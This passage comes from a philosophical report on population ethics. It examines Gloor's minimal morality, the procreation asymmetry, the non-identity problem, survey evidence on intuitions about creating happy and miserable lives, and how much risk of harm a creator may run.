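Suppose eight billion people are alive now, and each can expect 25 more units of well-being. They can leave a distant planet empty, or someone can bring about one of the four outcomes below. A new happy life contains 50 units of well-being, and a new life of torment contains −100. These numbers are invented, and the totalist's conclusions depend on them more than anyone else's do.

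| Outcome | Totalism | Person-affecting view | Suffering-focused ethics | Rights view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mass torment:** 10 billion new tormented lives | Terrible (−1,000 billion) | Terrible for 10 billion people | Terrible | Wrongs 10 billion people |
| **Mixed world:** 9 billion new happy lives and 1 billion new tormented lives | Good (+350 billion) | Bad for 1 billion people, with no benefit to anyone else to set against it | Bad, unless happiness also has enough weight | Wrongs 1 billion people |
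| **Painless extinction:** everyone alive dies in her sleep and nobody follows | Bad (−200 billion, not counting lost future generations) | Bad for 8 billion people | Best of the four if only suffering counts; bad if killing or frustrated wishes matter enough | Wrongs 8 billion people |
| **Small happy population:** 1 million new happy lives | Slightly good (+0.05 billion) | Neither good nor bad | No objection | No objection |

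All four views condemn mass torment, and none gives anyone a reason to object to the small happy population. This is the pattern Gloor needs, but it depends on choosing suitable versions of the views. On a person-affecting view, one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for someone. The table uses a version that *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) calls asymmetric, on which being created with a bad life can make a person worse off, but being created with a good life cannot make her better off. Other people with person-affecting views think it makes no sense to compare any life with never existing, so for them mass torment on a new planet is not worse for anyone. Similarly, the rights view must include a right that people can hold against anyone who knowingly creates them for a life of torment.

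People who give priority to reducing suffering disagree about extinction. Knutsson and Vinding point out that many of them also accept rights that forbid killing, or think that death harms someone who wants to live. In a familiar thought experiment, someone could painlessly end a paradise to prevent a single pinprick. Gloor says that minimal morality forbids this because of what the inhabitants want. A totalist would also condemn extinction, but only if she expects the future to be good on balance.

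The mixed world is where weighing comes back. Suppose that a person counts each unit of suffering k times as heavily as a unit of happiness. If H is the number of happy lives and S the number of tormented ones, the value of the new world is

V = 50H − 100kS

With nine billion happy lives and one billion tormented ones, V is 450 − 100k, in billions. If suffering and happiness count equally, k is 1 and V is +350. If k is 5, V is −50. V changes sign at k = 4.5, and people who agree on every fact about the planet can disagree about k.

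Knutsson and Vinding would not accept the world at any value of k. They think an outcome with severe suffering is bad overall, even if it also contains vast amounts of happiness. In their view, a victim who doesn't consent to unbearable suffering, and judges that nothing could outweigh it, can legitimately reject any claim that the outcome is desirable. They also describe the philosopher Ohlsson's 1979 principle that it is never acceptable to benefit people with acceptable lives if that means death, unbearable suffering or degradation for somebody else.

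The philosopher Thomas Hurka gives an example on the other side. Suppose we could create a world of billions of ecstatically happy people in which one person has a brief toothache. Strict negative utilitarians, who want only to minimise suffering, would have to prefer creating nothing, which Hurka calls absurd. His example doesn't affect Ohlsson's principle, since a toothache is neither unbearable nor degrading. But anyone who says that torment is bad enough to rule out creating a world, and a toothache is not, has to decide how bad suffering must be to rule it out, which is also a judgement about value.

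Gloor can't leave this question to the altruists, because his own rules depend on the answer. The billion tormented people would have complaints against their creators. But his exception clause excuses such an act if the creators followed a defensible view of what is best for possible people, and he counts totalism as defensible. A totalist could therefore excuse creating the mixed world with the same calculation that made her want to create it. Agreeing that torment is terrible doesn't settle what people ought to do about mixed futures.

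### Does a neutral standard beg the question?

Chappell doubts that anyone can find a purely neutral standard. In his comment on Gloor's essay, he compared the attempt to public reason liberalism, a family of theories that require political rules to be justifiable to all reasonable citizens. He said these theories are notorious for begging the question. Whoever decides which citizens are reasonable may be tempted to exclude those who would reject the proposed rules.

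In population ethics, we have to decide whose objections count. Under minimal morality, a person who exists and suffers can object, but happy people who never come into existence cannot, so their absence raises no objection. A totalist still thinks the missing happiness is a serious moral loss. If she agrees that only objections count, she gives up a large part of her view.

Chappell also thinks that philosophers can compare outcomes without believing in a mysterious property of goodness. They only need reasons to prefer one outcome to another, and he counts the happiness of possible people as such a reason.

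Gloor granted that his answer might be a little naive. He thinks people can recognise what "don't be a jerk" means even though the idea is fuzzy, and can agree on it more easily because it requires so little of them. This seems right about clear cases such as the doomed mind. But a norm can be easy to recognise without being neutral. In many places, for example, everyone once found it obvious that a decent person didn't marry outside his religion.

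He is more specific about preferences between outcomes. He doesn't accept "preferable" as a basic concept, but he would accept defining one thing as preferable to another if philosophically sophisticated people trying to work out morality came to agree that it is. He lists some difficulties with this definition: it is unclear who counts as an expert, experts might agree only because they happen to share the same attitudes, and their opinions change over the centuries. Still, he finds the definition intelligible, and is fairly confident that nothing satisfies it.

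That confidence is hard to combine with the argument that people agree about evils. If sophisticated people of every school agreed that an empty planet was better than a planet of pure torment, then by Gloor's definition the empty planet would really be better. He might answer that they would have to agree on a whole account of morality, not just on a single comparison. Or he could concede the point without giving up much. He would be accepting part of an objective axiology, but only about torment, and he would still not have to say whether happy lives are worth adding.

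Conceding this would also give Gloor a better answer to Chappell. The duty would then rest on some judgements about value, but only on ones that totalists share with their opponents. A totalist could accept the duty as a partial description of her duties without agreeing that complaints are all that matter. If Gloor also says that the absence of happy people gives nobody a reason for anything, he is siding against totalists.

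### Theories that keep only the bad half

Some writers who care about extreme suffering see no need to be neutral between theories of value. Teo Ajantaival (2024), for example, defends what he calls minimalist axiologies in a book of essays written for the Center for Reducing Suffering. Despite the similar name, a minimalist axiology differs from minimal morality because it is a complete theory of value. It contains only bad things, so the less there is of them, the better. On this view, things like friendship and joy have value only because they reduce or prevent problems.

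Ajantaival mainly wants to reject what he calls the offsetting premise, the assumption that enough independent goods can always make up for any independent bads. He illustrates it with a "rollercoaster" life that alternates between unbearable agony and great pleasure. The premise implies that this life is better than a completely untroubled one if the pleasures last long enough. He thinks philosophers rarely say what justifies the premise. Once he drops it, he can reject the mixed world without choosing a value for k, because there is nothing on the positive side to weigh.

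Gloor and Ajantaival both deny that happiness has intrinsic value, but Ajantaival thinks that some things are bad in themselves, while Gloor thinks that nothing is good or bad except in relation to somebody's interests and goals. Gloor says that his criticism of intrinsic value isn't about whether good things can outweigh bad ones. A person who accepts minimal morality can still think that the happy people on a mixed planet make up for the others, which a minimalist axiology rules out.

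Matti Häyry's theory is closer to minimal morality in practice. *Exit Duty Generator* (Häyry, 2023) revises negative utilitarianism to deal with the objection that it requires the end of all sentient life. Häyry still gives happiness no weight of its own, but he replaces the aim of minimising suffering with two fundamental needs he treats as equally important: the need not to suffer and the need not to have one's autonomy "dwarfed".

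Häyry turns these needs into duties with a series of questions. Suppose that something threatens to frustrate a person's fundamental needs.

1. If she accepts it autonomously, nobody has a duty to prevent it.
2. If she doesn't accept it but can avoid it by herself, it is prudent for her to do so, and other people only have to stay out of her way.
3. If she can't avoid it, someone has a provisional duty to help her.
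4. If helping her would frustrate someone else's fundamental needs, the theory gives no final answer, and people have to defer the case to a wider ethical inquiry.

On this view, mass torment is a clear case, since the victims don't accept their suffering and can't escape it. The view also lets Häyry forbid extinction by force. He imagines a Big Red Button that would make humanity disappear at once, and says that nobody may press it, because humanity can collectively accept its own continued suffering. But the people who accept the suffering may not be the ones who suffer most. Knutsson and Vinding emphasise that some victims are too distressed to consent to anything, or belong to a species that can't. Häyry would let individuals who dissent end their own lives, but helpless victims can't do that.

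Committing to a theory of value also makes Häyry's view more controversial. Unlike Gloor, he thinks people have a strong provisional duty not to have children, because every child will suffer to some extent and its happiness doesn't count. He leaves the final decision to further inquiry, and he says that he posits this negative starting point without defending it in detail. His axiology also doesn't settle how to weigh fundamental needs that conflict, so he has to defer those cases.

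### Agreement between rival theories

People can also act together without settling what is valuable if their different axiologies all lead to the same conclusion. Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2020), in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics*, argue that this is true of climate change. Climate policies affect how many people will live, and philosophers have proved that every theory about the value of different populations conflicts with something that most people find obvious. The paper argues that governments can still know what to do about the climate before philosophers have solved population ethics.

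Arrhenius and colleagues reply that the theories may disagree about value and still recommend the same policy. They imagine a programme in developing countries that improves the education and social status of girls and women. The women's lives improve, and they choose to have fewer children, so some people who would have had good lives are never born. But the programme also slows climate change and speeds up development, so more people can live good lives later, and those lives are better on average. If the later gains in numbers exceed the earlier losses, people who want the highest total well-being and people who want the highest average should both support the programme. So should people who care most about the worst off, if their lives improve too. Arrhenius and colleagues admit that no social scientist could be certain of all these effects.

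They also give an example that is closer to an extreme outcome. If a set of future lives would certainly contain nothing but terrible suffering, if preventing those lives would also prevent some carbon emissions, and if nothing else was relevant, they say that every plausible population axiology would recommend not creating them. A short calculation shows how far this is true of totals and averages. Suppose that n people have an average well-being of m, and someone adds a person with a well-being of −100. The changes are:

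- Total: −100
- Average: (nm − 100)/(n + 1) − m = −(100 + m)/(n + 1)

The total always falls. The average also falls if m is greater than −100, as it is in any world that isn't already dreadful. But if everyone else is already worse off than the newcomer, adding her raises the average, so someone who cared only about averages would call another life of torment an improvement. Most philosophers consider this a good reason to reject such a theory, so they can still say that all *plausible* theories agree. But they are then using the judgment about torment to decide which theories are plausible, so they can't also use those theories as independent evidence for that judgment.

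This kind of agreement is not the same as neutrality. Arrhenius and colleagues say that policy analysis requires an axiology, but that it may not matter which one. They also warn that there may be no single policy that is best on every theory. A politician with limited influence might need to know *how much* worse it would be to cut emissions by 95% instead of 100%, and people with different axiologies can disagree about that even if they all prefer 100%. Someone choosing between reducing the risk of mass torment and doing something else has the same problem.

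The paper also considers restricting the principles of population ethics to populations of realistic size, because many of the paradoxes involve unlimited populations. The restriction helps less for very large futures. The authors use an estimate of 10⁵⁸ simulated human lives as an upper limit. If a wonderful life is at least 100 times as good as one barely worth living, a totalist must still prefer some population of barely good lives within that limit to 10⁵⁶ wonderful ones. Suffering risks also concern astronomical numbers, so people who worry about them can't assume that rival theories will give similar verdicts.

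### What surveys have found

Whether the duty is uncontroversial depends partly on what people think, which psychologists have begun to study. Caviola and colleagues ran nine experiments with 5,776 participants, mostly recruited in the United States through online platforms. One experiment, with 157 participants, resembles the opening case of the doomed mind. Participants imagined adding one person, with a life of either misery or bliss, to a world of one million people whose lives were exactly neutral. They rated each change from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 for no difference.

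On average, participants gave 3.08 to adding the miserable person and 5.06 to adding the happy one. They thought the happy person improved the world about as much as the miserable one made it worse. This counts against the idea that most people are neutral about adding happy lives, but not against a duty to avoid creating miserable ones, which totalists also accept. The researchers had not registered this experiment in advance, but in a follow-up, participants again thought it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones.

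Not everyone agreed about miserable lives, though. In an earlier study by the economist Dean Spears, which Caviola and colleagues review, 69% of participants thought that a smaller population with bad lives was better than a larger one, and the rest disagreed or were indifferent. Caviola and colleagues also found that participants would add suffering people to an already miserable world if this raised average welfare, which is the exception in the calculation above. When the researchers prompted participants to reflect, they more strongly preferred the population with the better total welfare, so their willingness to add suffering people may be partly a mistake.

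Other experiments concern mixed worlds. In one, 474 people considered happiness that felt like falling in love and unhappiness that felt like torture. One group was asked what share of a population would have to be happy for the world to be better than nothing, and a second group was asked what share of everyone's time would have to be happy. The average answers were about 76% of people and about 75% of the time. By this standard the mixed world in the table is a good one, since 90% of its people are happy and the rest are tormented. But answers varied a lot, and someone one standard deviation above the average would have wanted about 93% to be happy and so would have rejected that world.

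One possible explanation is that torture is more intense than falling in love. In another experiment, the researchers described mild happiness and mild unhappiness to 278 participants and stipulated that the two were equally intense. The average answers fell to about 62% of people and 60% of the time, but the most common answer to both questions was 51%, and 37% of participants required no more than that. So the public, like the philosophers, includes many people who weigh happiness and suffering equally and many who do not.

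People become more cautious when they have to create a world themselves. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* reports a pilot study by Caviola and colleagues in which 172 people said when they would press a button to create a new world. On average, they wanted about 100 happy people for every unhappy one. By that standard, nobody should create the mixed world. The comparison is rough, since the studies used different questions and a few very high answers can greatly raise an average ratio. But it suggests that people may call a world better than nothing and still think they shouldn't create it, and the second judgment is the relevant one for a duty.

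Population size also affected participants' preferences. In another of the experiments, according to the Center for Reducing Suffering, participants preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000, but one billion happy people to ten billion. With unhappy people they always preferred the smaller population, and more strongly as the numbers grew. The Center infers that governments which represented these preferences would give more priority to preventing the worst futures than to creating huge happy ones, though it doesn't claim that this would make the priority right. The Center campaigns against suffering, and its argument extends the trend far beyond the numbers in the experiment. Participants may also have worried about overpopulation, although the researchers told them to assume there was none. The Center's article also cites a survey of 14,866 people by the Future of Life Institute, which works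 on risks from powerful technologies. About a third of them ranked "minimizing suffering" first among the aims of a future civilisation.

The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, asked two experts to assess the experiments. In *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022 Population ethical intuitions*, Stijn Bruers expressed only weak confidence in the finding that people value new happy and unhappy lives symmetrically. He expects the answers to depend on which other populations people can choose from. David Reinstein, who introduced the evaluations, called the research a strong start that needs follow-up. None of the questions described here was about whether it would be wrong to create a miserable life, or whether a person could excuse it by her own theory of what is best, so totalists and their opponents could agree on every rating and still disagree about that excuse.

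## What is owed to people who do not exist yet?

Someone can agree that a miserable life makes the world worse without thinking that its creator has wronged anybody. To get from the first judgement to the second, Gloor imagines a court hearing in which possible people speak up for their interests and goals before those who might create them. The hearing is meant to show what creators owe to beings at their mercy.

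### Complaints and appeals

What possible people can ask of a creator depends on her goals. If she only wants to avoid being a jerk, they have to rely on complaints, which are objections that no fair-minded person can defensibly ignore. If she already wants to do what is best for them, they can also make appeals, in which they can ask for anything.

Appeals from possible people tend to conflict. In Gloor's imagined hearing, one possible person asks for the best chance of existing with a good life and accepts some risk of a bad one. Another asks for the smallest chance of a bad life and says he wouldn't be grateful for a good one. No creator can fully grant both requests, and Gloor thinks that choosing between them takes a further judgement about value. Complaints are supposed to conflict less. For example, both people would object to being created if their lives were certain to be terrible.

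Gloor gives three sample complaints, which he phrases as rules for creators:

- Don't create minds that regret being born.
- Don't put new minds in circumstances that only partly fulfil their interests, if you could easily have provided better ones.
- Don't create minds destined for constant misery, even if you also built them to prefer existing to not existing.

A mind that regrets being born has judged its own life. The rule about poor circumstances covers more cases, because it also protects lives that are well worth living. A parent who could easily feed her child well but feeds him badly can't defend herself by saying that he is still glad to be alive. The rule about misery goes further still, since it treats a complaint as valid even though the mind itself would rather exist.

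None of these rules is absolute, because the exception clause excuses a creator who followed a defensible view of what is best for possible people. Gloor's example is a totalist who creates a very large number of slightly happy people instead of a few very happy ones. If accused of settling for second-rate lives, she can answer that she was trying to do the best for possible people as a group. This report later covers what else the clause might excuse when someone is deciding about a whole future.

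### Why only the created can complain

All three complaints come from minds that somebody has created. A happy person whom nobody created cannot complain, so the hearing reproduces the procreation asymmetry between miserable and happy lives. Jan Narveson first formulated the asymmetry in 1967, according to *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry*. The paper calls anyone whose life is worth living "happy", even if that life is quite dull, and anyone whose life is not worth living "miserable".

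Most people seem to take the asymmetry for granted in practice. Frick quotes John Broome, a philosopher who argued against it for almost fifteen years and still found it intuitive. Broome observes that when people judge the value of safer roads, they ignore the well-being of the descendants of the people saved, although it usually adds up to much more than that of the people saved.

Gloor gives two reasons for building the asymmetry into minimal morality. One is that avoiding the creation of miserable minds usually demands less than creating happy ones. But this reason disappears when creation is easy. If someone could create a happy mind by pressing a button, the effort involved would be no better an excuse than it is for leaving a child to drown. Most of the weight therefore falls on his other reason, which is about singling people out. It can be set out in steps:

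1. Possible minds have no common psychology. Some would be grateful to exist, some wouldn't mind never existing, and some would want to exist only under certain conditions. Nobody can do right by all of them.
2. Someone who declines to create a happy mind does less than she could for the minds that would have been grateful, but she doesn't pick out any of them.
3. Someone who creates a mind picks out that mind from all the others.
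4. If she could foresee that it would be miserable, she can't plead that another mind would have been content in its place, because she didn't create the other mind.
5. So by creating a miserable mind she disrespects someone in particular, and by declining to create a happy one she does not.

A totalist can accept most of this and still ask why picking someone out matters so much. A company that lets poison into the water supply wrongs the child who falls ill, even though it didn't pick her out. She can complain because she exists and is ill. Gloor's argument seems to depend instead on the fact that the miserable mind will exist to complain, while the uncreated happy mind won't.

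That brings Gloor close to what Frick calls actualism, the view that an agent gets reasons only from the well-being of people who live at some point, given what she does. Derek Parfit, whose book *Reasons and Persons* (1984) shaped most later work on population ethics, considered and rejected this explanation of the asymmetry. One difficulty is that people need to know whether an act is wrong before they perform it, and under actualism the answer can depend on whether they perform it. Frick illustrates this with an agent who must create either J, who would live in agony for 25 years, or K, who would live in agony for 50 years. The other person will never exist. If she creates J, only J's well-being counts, so she ought to have created K instead. If she creates K, the same reasoning implies that she ought to have created J.

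Gloor can avoid this result. He asks what a mind would say if it came to exist, and a creator can work that out in advance for both J and K. Both would complain, but Gloor also holds that choosing the lesser of several evils is always defensible, so she may create J if she has to create one of them. But calling J's life the lesser evil means comparing his suffering with that of someone who would exist only if he did not. That comparison seems unobjectionable when both lives are terrible, but it is much harder to base a complaint on it when both are worth living.

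### The willing slave

A creator can also try to make sure that nobody will complain. Suppose an engineer designs slaves who don't mind working hard in miserable conditions, or who would rather endure anything than die. In court, they would say they were content to have been created. The singling-out argument doesn't help them, because the engineer did pick them out and they don't object.

Gloor thinks the engineer has still acted like a jerk. He bases this on the engineer's decision rather than the slaves' testimony. The engineer showed no concern in that decision for the beings he was about to create. If he had, he would have made minds that resist exploitation and aren't torn between terrible pain and a determination to keep existing. Gloor thinks the only reason to build such a conflicted mind is to get away with not caring about its well-being, and that no fair-minded person can defend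 this motive.

This verdict seems right, but it changes a complaint from an objection by the person affected to one that an observer raises on behalf of somebody who would withdraw it. A test based on motives would also clear another engineer who sincerely believed that a strong wish to live makes any life worth having. He would be showing concern in his own way, but his slaves would be just as miserable. Gloor can condemn him too only by saying that their misery is bad for them whatever they prefer.

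Gloor can't forbid creators to influence what new people will want, because nobody can create a person without doing so, and he thinks leaving it to chance would be worse. In one example, a creator makes Ramon, who is grateful to exist, instead of Nadieshda, who is detached from life and would have regarded the same life as neutral. Gloor accepts this to some degree, but he objects if the creator exploits Ramon's gratitude to give him worse circumstances.

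One could turn this into a test by asking whether the creator would have chosen the same psychology if he had been obliged to treat every possible mind equally well. Ramon's creator might well have, but the engineer would have had no use for slaves who tolerate misery if he hadn't planned to make them miserable. A mind that loves hard work and doesn't suffer from it is a more difficult case, and might pass the test.

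### People and promises

Frick's defence of the asymmetry depends more on the kind of reason a person's well-being provides than on who gets picked out. He thinks that creating people and making promises show the same asymmetry because they have the same structure. Someone who makes a promise gives another person a claim to a certain action. In a sense she creates a promisee, as parents create a child, and her reasons to keep the promise depend on the promisee's claim. If she never makes the promise, nobody has the claim, so she hasn't failed to do anything she owed.

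Frick generalises this with the idea of a normative standard, which applies only to outcomes that contain whatever gives the standard its force. For a promise, that is the promisee's claim, and for procreation, it is the existence of a person who matters morally.

| | Promising | Creating a person |
|---|---|---|
| The agent meets the standard | She promises to walk a neighbour's dog, and walks it | She creates someone whose life is worth living |
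| The agent fails the standard | She promises to walk the dog, and doesn't | She creates someone whose life is not worth living |
| No standard applies | She makes no promise | She creates nobody |

According to Frick, an agent has a reason to avoid failing a standard, but no reason to prefer meeting it to staying outside its scope. He acknowledges that this notion is itself asymmetrical and that relying on it alone would beg the question, so he first argues that well-being matters only because the people who have it matter.

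He also explains why it isn't enough to say that harming people is worse than failing to benefit them. Our reasons against creating a miserable life seem just as strong as our reasons against making an existing life miserable. But our reasons to create a happy person, if we have any, seem far weaker than our reasons to make an existing person happy. A general priority for avoiding harm wouldn't explain why creation makes a difference to benefits and not to harms.

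Chappell objected to Gloor that, if lives are like promises, a good life is merely a wrong avoided. He develops this criticism in *Against Conditional Beneficence*, arguing that "If I create someone, her life is worth living" is logically equivalent to "I don't both create someone and leave her with a life not worth living". Anyone who takes this as her aim is only trying to avoid a bad combination. On this view, Chappell says, people are "all moral downside, no intrinsic upside".

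Chappell also thinks that Frick's supporting argument would prove too much. Frick says that if a happy person never exists, there is nobody whose missing happiness could be a moral concern. By the same reasoning, if a miserable person never exists, there is nobody for whose sake we could be glad that the misery is absent. Frick answers that the reason against creating her comes from the world in which she exists and suffers. Chappell agrees, but replies that a reason for creating a happy person could come from the world in which that person exists and flourishes. Frick needs a further reason for counting only the suffering in advance, and Chappell doesn't think he gives one.

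Gloor answers that the analogy is mainly about creators' responsibilities. On this reading, if keeping a promise only avoids something bad, the analogy implies that *competent parenting* only avoids something bad. Gloor thinks even this is only partly true. A good parent deserves little praise insofar as she does what she would be a jerk not to do. But she also makes the world better for a child who now exists, and in that respect she does something good.

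This is a reasonable defence of a moral minimum. A law against neglecting children doesn't disparage them by leaving out their value, and a totalist who thinks that happy children add value to the world can include that view in her ambitious morality. The defence is less useful to Frick, who wants the asymmetry to hold throughout morality. Gloor must also still rely on the singling-out argument to explain why a creator with no special ambitions must listen to a mind that would regret existing but may ignore one that would be grateful.

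### Child A now or child B later

Many lives are worth living even though their creator could have produced a better one. Gloor considers a choice between having child A now and delaying pregnancy by a few days to have child B, who would be healthier and better off. Waiting would not give A a better life, because a later conception would involve a different sperm cell and so produce a different child. Almost everyone thinks the mother should wait if waiting would not burden her. But if she doesn't wait, it is hard to say whom she has wronged. A's life is worth living and he could not have had a better start, while B never exists. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

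Frick contrasts a choice of this kind with one where the child's identity is already settled. A pregnant woman can undergo a simple procedure that will make the child she is carrying very happy instead of moderately happy. If she refuses, the child can say that he could have had the better life, and Gloor's rule about poor circumstances supports his complaint. Child A has no such complaint, even though the difference in happiness may be the same. Parfit thought that this makes no moral difference. Frick notes that one could disagree, on the grounds that the pregnant woman wrongs her child and the mother who doesn't wait wrongs nobody.

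Theories that exclude some group of people from consideration do badly here. Frick examines several:

- If only people who exist now count, as Heyd says in one passage, then neither child counts.
- If only people who will exist whatever the mother does count, then neither child counts either.
- If only people who ever actually live count, then A counts once his mother has conceived him, but he has nothing to complain about.

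These exclusions were attractive because they implied that we don't owe it to possible happy people to create them. But they also rule out objections on B's behalf. Totalism recommends waiting because B's life would contain more well-being, but a totalist has to give up the asymmetry.

Gloor proposes thinking of possible people as a group with shared interests. In his essay, a creator could make Ali, whose life would be great, but instead makes Cynthia, whose life will be mediocre. Gloor thinks the creator hasn't harmed Cynthia but has violated the interests of new people as a group. A reader objected that groups have no interests beyond those of their members, so comparing groups looks like comparing how much value they contain. Gloor replied by sketching a procedure in which two possible children, A and B, choose a rule for their creator from behind a veil of ignorance like Rawls's. He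 thinks they would want a rule that favours creating the better-off child.

It helps to work this through with invented numbers. Suppose that A's life would contain 40 units of well-being and B's 60, and let n be the value that the two of them place on never existing. Behind the veil, each has an even chance of being A or B:

- Have A now: ½ × 40 + ½ × n = 20 + n/2
- Have B later: ½ × 60 + ½ × n = 30 + n/2

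Waiting is better by 10 units whatever n is, so people who disagree about whether a happy life is better than none can still agree about A and B. This suits a duty meant to leave that question open.

They can't expect the same agreement if the options contain different numbers of people. Suppose the choice is between one child with 60 units and two other children with 40 each. There are now three possible people behind the veil, and each has an equal chance of being any of them:

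- One child: (60 + 2n)/3
- Two children: (80 + n)/3

People behind the veil would prefer one child only if n, the value they give to never existing, is greater than 20. They would choose two children if n is zero, as a totalist would, and one if they regard never existing as no worse than a life of 50 units. The veil is also a problem for the asymmetry, because anyone who sets n at zero would rather have the creator make a happy child than nobody.

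Gloor limits this problem by letting the people behind the veil make a demand only when one act is worse than another on basically all defensible views of population ethics. Defensible views disagree about numbers, so this removes that dispute, but it might also remove the demand that the mother have B. Gloor says elsewhere that minimal morality is equally neutral about creating a perfect life and creating a quite good one, and he regards person-affecting views that share this neutrality as defensible. Someone with such a view might not care whether the mother had A or B.

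Gloor admits that his proposal is unfinished. He recognizes that people behind the veil might agree on a theory of value, which he wanted to do without, and that their demands will depend on which possible people we imagine there. He also lists the non-identity problem as an open question, but doubts that any particular solution would change effective altruists' practical priorities.

### Other ways to prefer child B

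Other philosophers have looked for a theory that keeps the asymmetry and also implies that the mother should wait. Aaron (2023), in *A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem*, offers a single explanation for both. As the title suggests, expectations in the field are modest.

Frick presents his theory as a middle way between totalism and views on which an act can be wrong only if it is bad or worse for someone. He adds what he calls the Selection Requirement. If the mother is going to create someone, she has a reason to create the child with the better life rather than the other, but she still has no reason to create either rather than nobody. Similarly, a mountaineer who can choose between a modern oxygen mask and the kind Edmund Hillary had in 1953 has a reason to take the modern one if she climbs Everest at all.

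Chappell calls this a neat move but doubts that it works. Suppose A has a congenital condition that makes a moderately good life the best he could have. His mother could then fully meet the standard for A's life, while B's much better life might still fall short of the best B could have. Frick's principle would seem to favour A. If it covered animals, it might also favour worms that are as happy as worms can be over people who are 99% as happy as people can be.

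Frick can reply that every life's well-being is measured by the same standard, which has no upper limit. Chappell thinks this fits badly with the idea that our reasons come from each individual's own claims. A happy chicken's life is less rich than a human life, but that doesn't make it a failure by any standard of the chicken's own.

Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, distinguishes reasons that can morally require an act from reasons that can only permit it. The suffering in a future life is a requiring reason not to create that life. The happiness in it is a permitting reason, so people may have children who will suffer to some extent, but they don't have to have any. This preserves the asymmetry without implying that ordinary parents act wrongly. It also gives the mother a reason to wait if A's poor health would cause him to suffer more than B. If A would suffer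 no more than B but would enjoy life less, these claims alone wouldn't imply that she should wait.

Christopher Meacham and Teruji Thomas develop more formal theories, which Gloor cites as similar in direction to his own proposal. In "Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations" (2012), Meacham measures the harm to a person by how far her life falls short of the best she could have had in any available outcome, counting never existing as zero. A child with a life of −100 therefore suffers a harm of 100, while an uncreated happy child suffers none, because people who never exist suffer no harm. This gives the asymmetry. To handle the non-identity problem, Meacham pairs each person with a counterpart in the other outcomes, who may be a different person. If B is A's counterpart, A's life of 40 falls 20 short of B's 60, so the mother should wait. A might object that he has lost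 nothing, because B's life was never available to him.

In "The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term", first circulated in 2019, Thomas works out several complete theories, because people who accept the asymmetry must still choose how to develop it. He also addresses a structural problem for nearly everyone who wants to keep the asymmetry and prefer B. If the mother's only options are having A and having nobody, she may have A. If she could also have B, then having A is wrong, although having nobody is still allowed. So an option she doesn't take can make another option wrong. Gloor accepts such patterns because minimal morality isn't meant to rank outcomes from best to worst. Thomas wants a theory that can still guide choices among many options, and proposes a method for cases where the verdicts on pairs of options don't form a ranking. He and Meacham can say more than Gloor about particular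 choices, but they need precise rules for measuring and combining well-being, which people with different theories of value could reject.

In "Contractualism and the Non-Identity Problem" (2016), Elizabeth Finneron-Burns applies Scanlon's contractualist test to the creation of people. She argues that we owe a justification to people who will exist, but not to merely possible people who never will. She also argues that a person could reasonably reject a principle that leaves her with a life barely worth living, even if she would not have existed without it. Corey Katz reports that a number of philosophers believe Scanlon's theory both avoids the non-identity problem and solves it, for instance when an act causes someone to exist with incurable blindness.

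Gloor asks people to compare their lives with never having been born. Someone whose life is barely worth living would have to say he was slightly glad to have been born, but Finneron-Burns allows him to object anyway. It is hard to say what burden he could cite, since he would not have existed under a stricter principle. A contractualist can answer that being badly off is itself a ground for objection, regardless of who else might have existed instead. This answer is plausible, but someone who rejects it isn't obviously being unfair to anyone.

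On all these approaches, someone whose life is not worth living has a clear complaint. The doomed mind's creator can't defend himself by saying that it would otherwise never have existed, because it would have lost nothing by never existing. People with mediocre lives have a clear complaint only if someone could easily have given those same people better lives. This limits what distant generations can object to, since almost any large policy will affect who meets whom and therefore who is born. Most people alive three centuries after such a policy would not have existed without it, so they have no clear complaint against those who chose it if it leaves them with dull lives, though they do if it leaves them with lives they regret.

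## How likely and how foreseeable must a harm be?

The makers of the doomed mind know beforehand that its life will be miserable. Most people who create a miserable life don't know that they will, and everyone who has a child takes some risk of doing so. A duty to avoid only harms that are certain would almost never apply, but extending it to every imaginable harm would forbid people to have children or even drive to work.

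Three couples who want a child illustrate the range:

- *Certain harm.* A test has shown that any child the couple conceives this year will have a disease that causes constant agony.
- *Foreseeable harm.* The disease runs in both partners' families, but they don't bother to take the test.
- *Merely conceivable harm.* Neither family has any history of the disease, but the couple has read that it can also arise from an extremely rare mutation.

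Clearly, the couple who read about the mutation may go ahead and the couple with the test result should not. It is less clear what duties people have when they don't know about a risk but could have found out.

Gloor gives only a hint in *Population Ethics Without Axiology*, where he says that parents may have as many children as they like if the children are "happy in expectation". If this refers to an average, it is far too permissive. Suppose, as before, that a happy life contains 50 units of well-being and a life of torment −100, and let p be the chance of torment. The child is happy in expectation if

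50(1 − p) − 100p > 0

which is true whenever p is below one third. Parents could then accept a 30% chance of torment. Gloor probably had nothing so exact in mind, and he doesn't say how much risk a creator may take.

### Why simple limits fail

In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach asks a similar question about theories that forbid certain acts however much good they would do. Many people would refuse to torture an innocent child even if it were the best way to secure the happiness of a whole society, whatever its size. But it isn't obvious what they should say about a policy that only creates a *risk* that a child will be tortured.

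If minimal morality forbids any risk of torture, it forbids everything, because every act has some tiny chance of leading to torture. Forbidding only acts that are certain to lead to torture would rule out almost nothing, since people are never completely certain what their acts will lead to. A fixed limit avoids both problems, but small risks add up. Suppose that people may run any risk below 1%, and that every week they run a 0.1% risk of causing a child to be tortured. After n weeks, the chance that a child has been tortured is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which passes 1% in the eleventh week. Each week's risk is within the limit but the combined risk exceeds it, so the verdict depends on whether we describe the weeks separately or as one course of action.

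Lee-Stronach thinks that such theories can escape the problem by changing how they weigh doing right against doing good. They might always put avoiding wrongdoing first and use the good an act does only to break ties. This is extremely strict, since the slightest reduction in the risk of wronging someone would take priority over any amount of good. Or they might cap how much the good can count when it conflicts with the right. Suppose that torturing the child counts as −100 and that the total benefits to other people never count for more than 20. Then no benefit could justify torturing the child for certain, or running a 30% risk of it (−30), but a large enough benefit could justify a 10% risk (−10).

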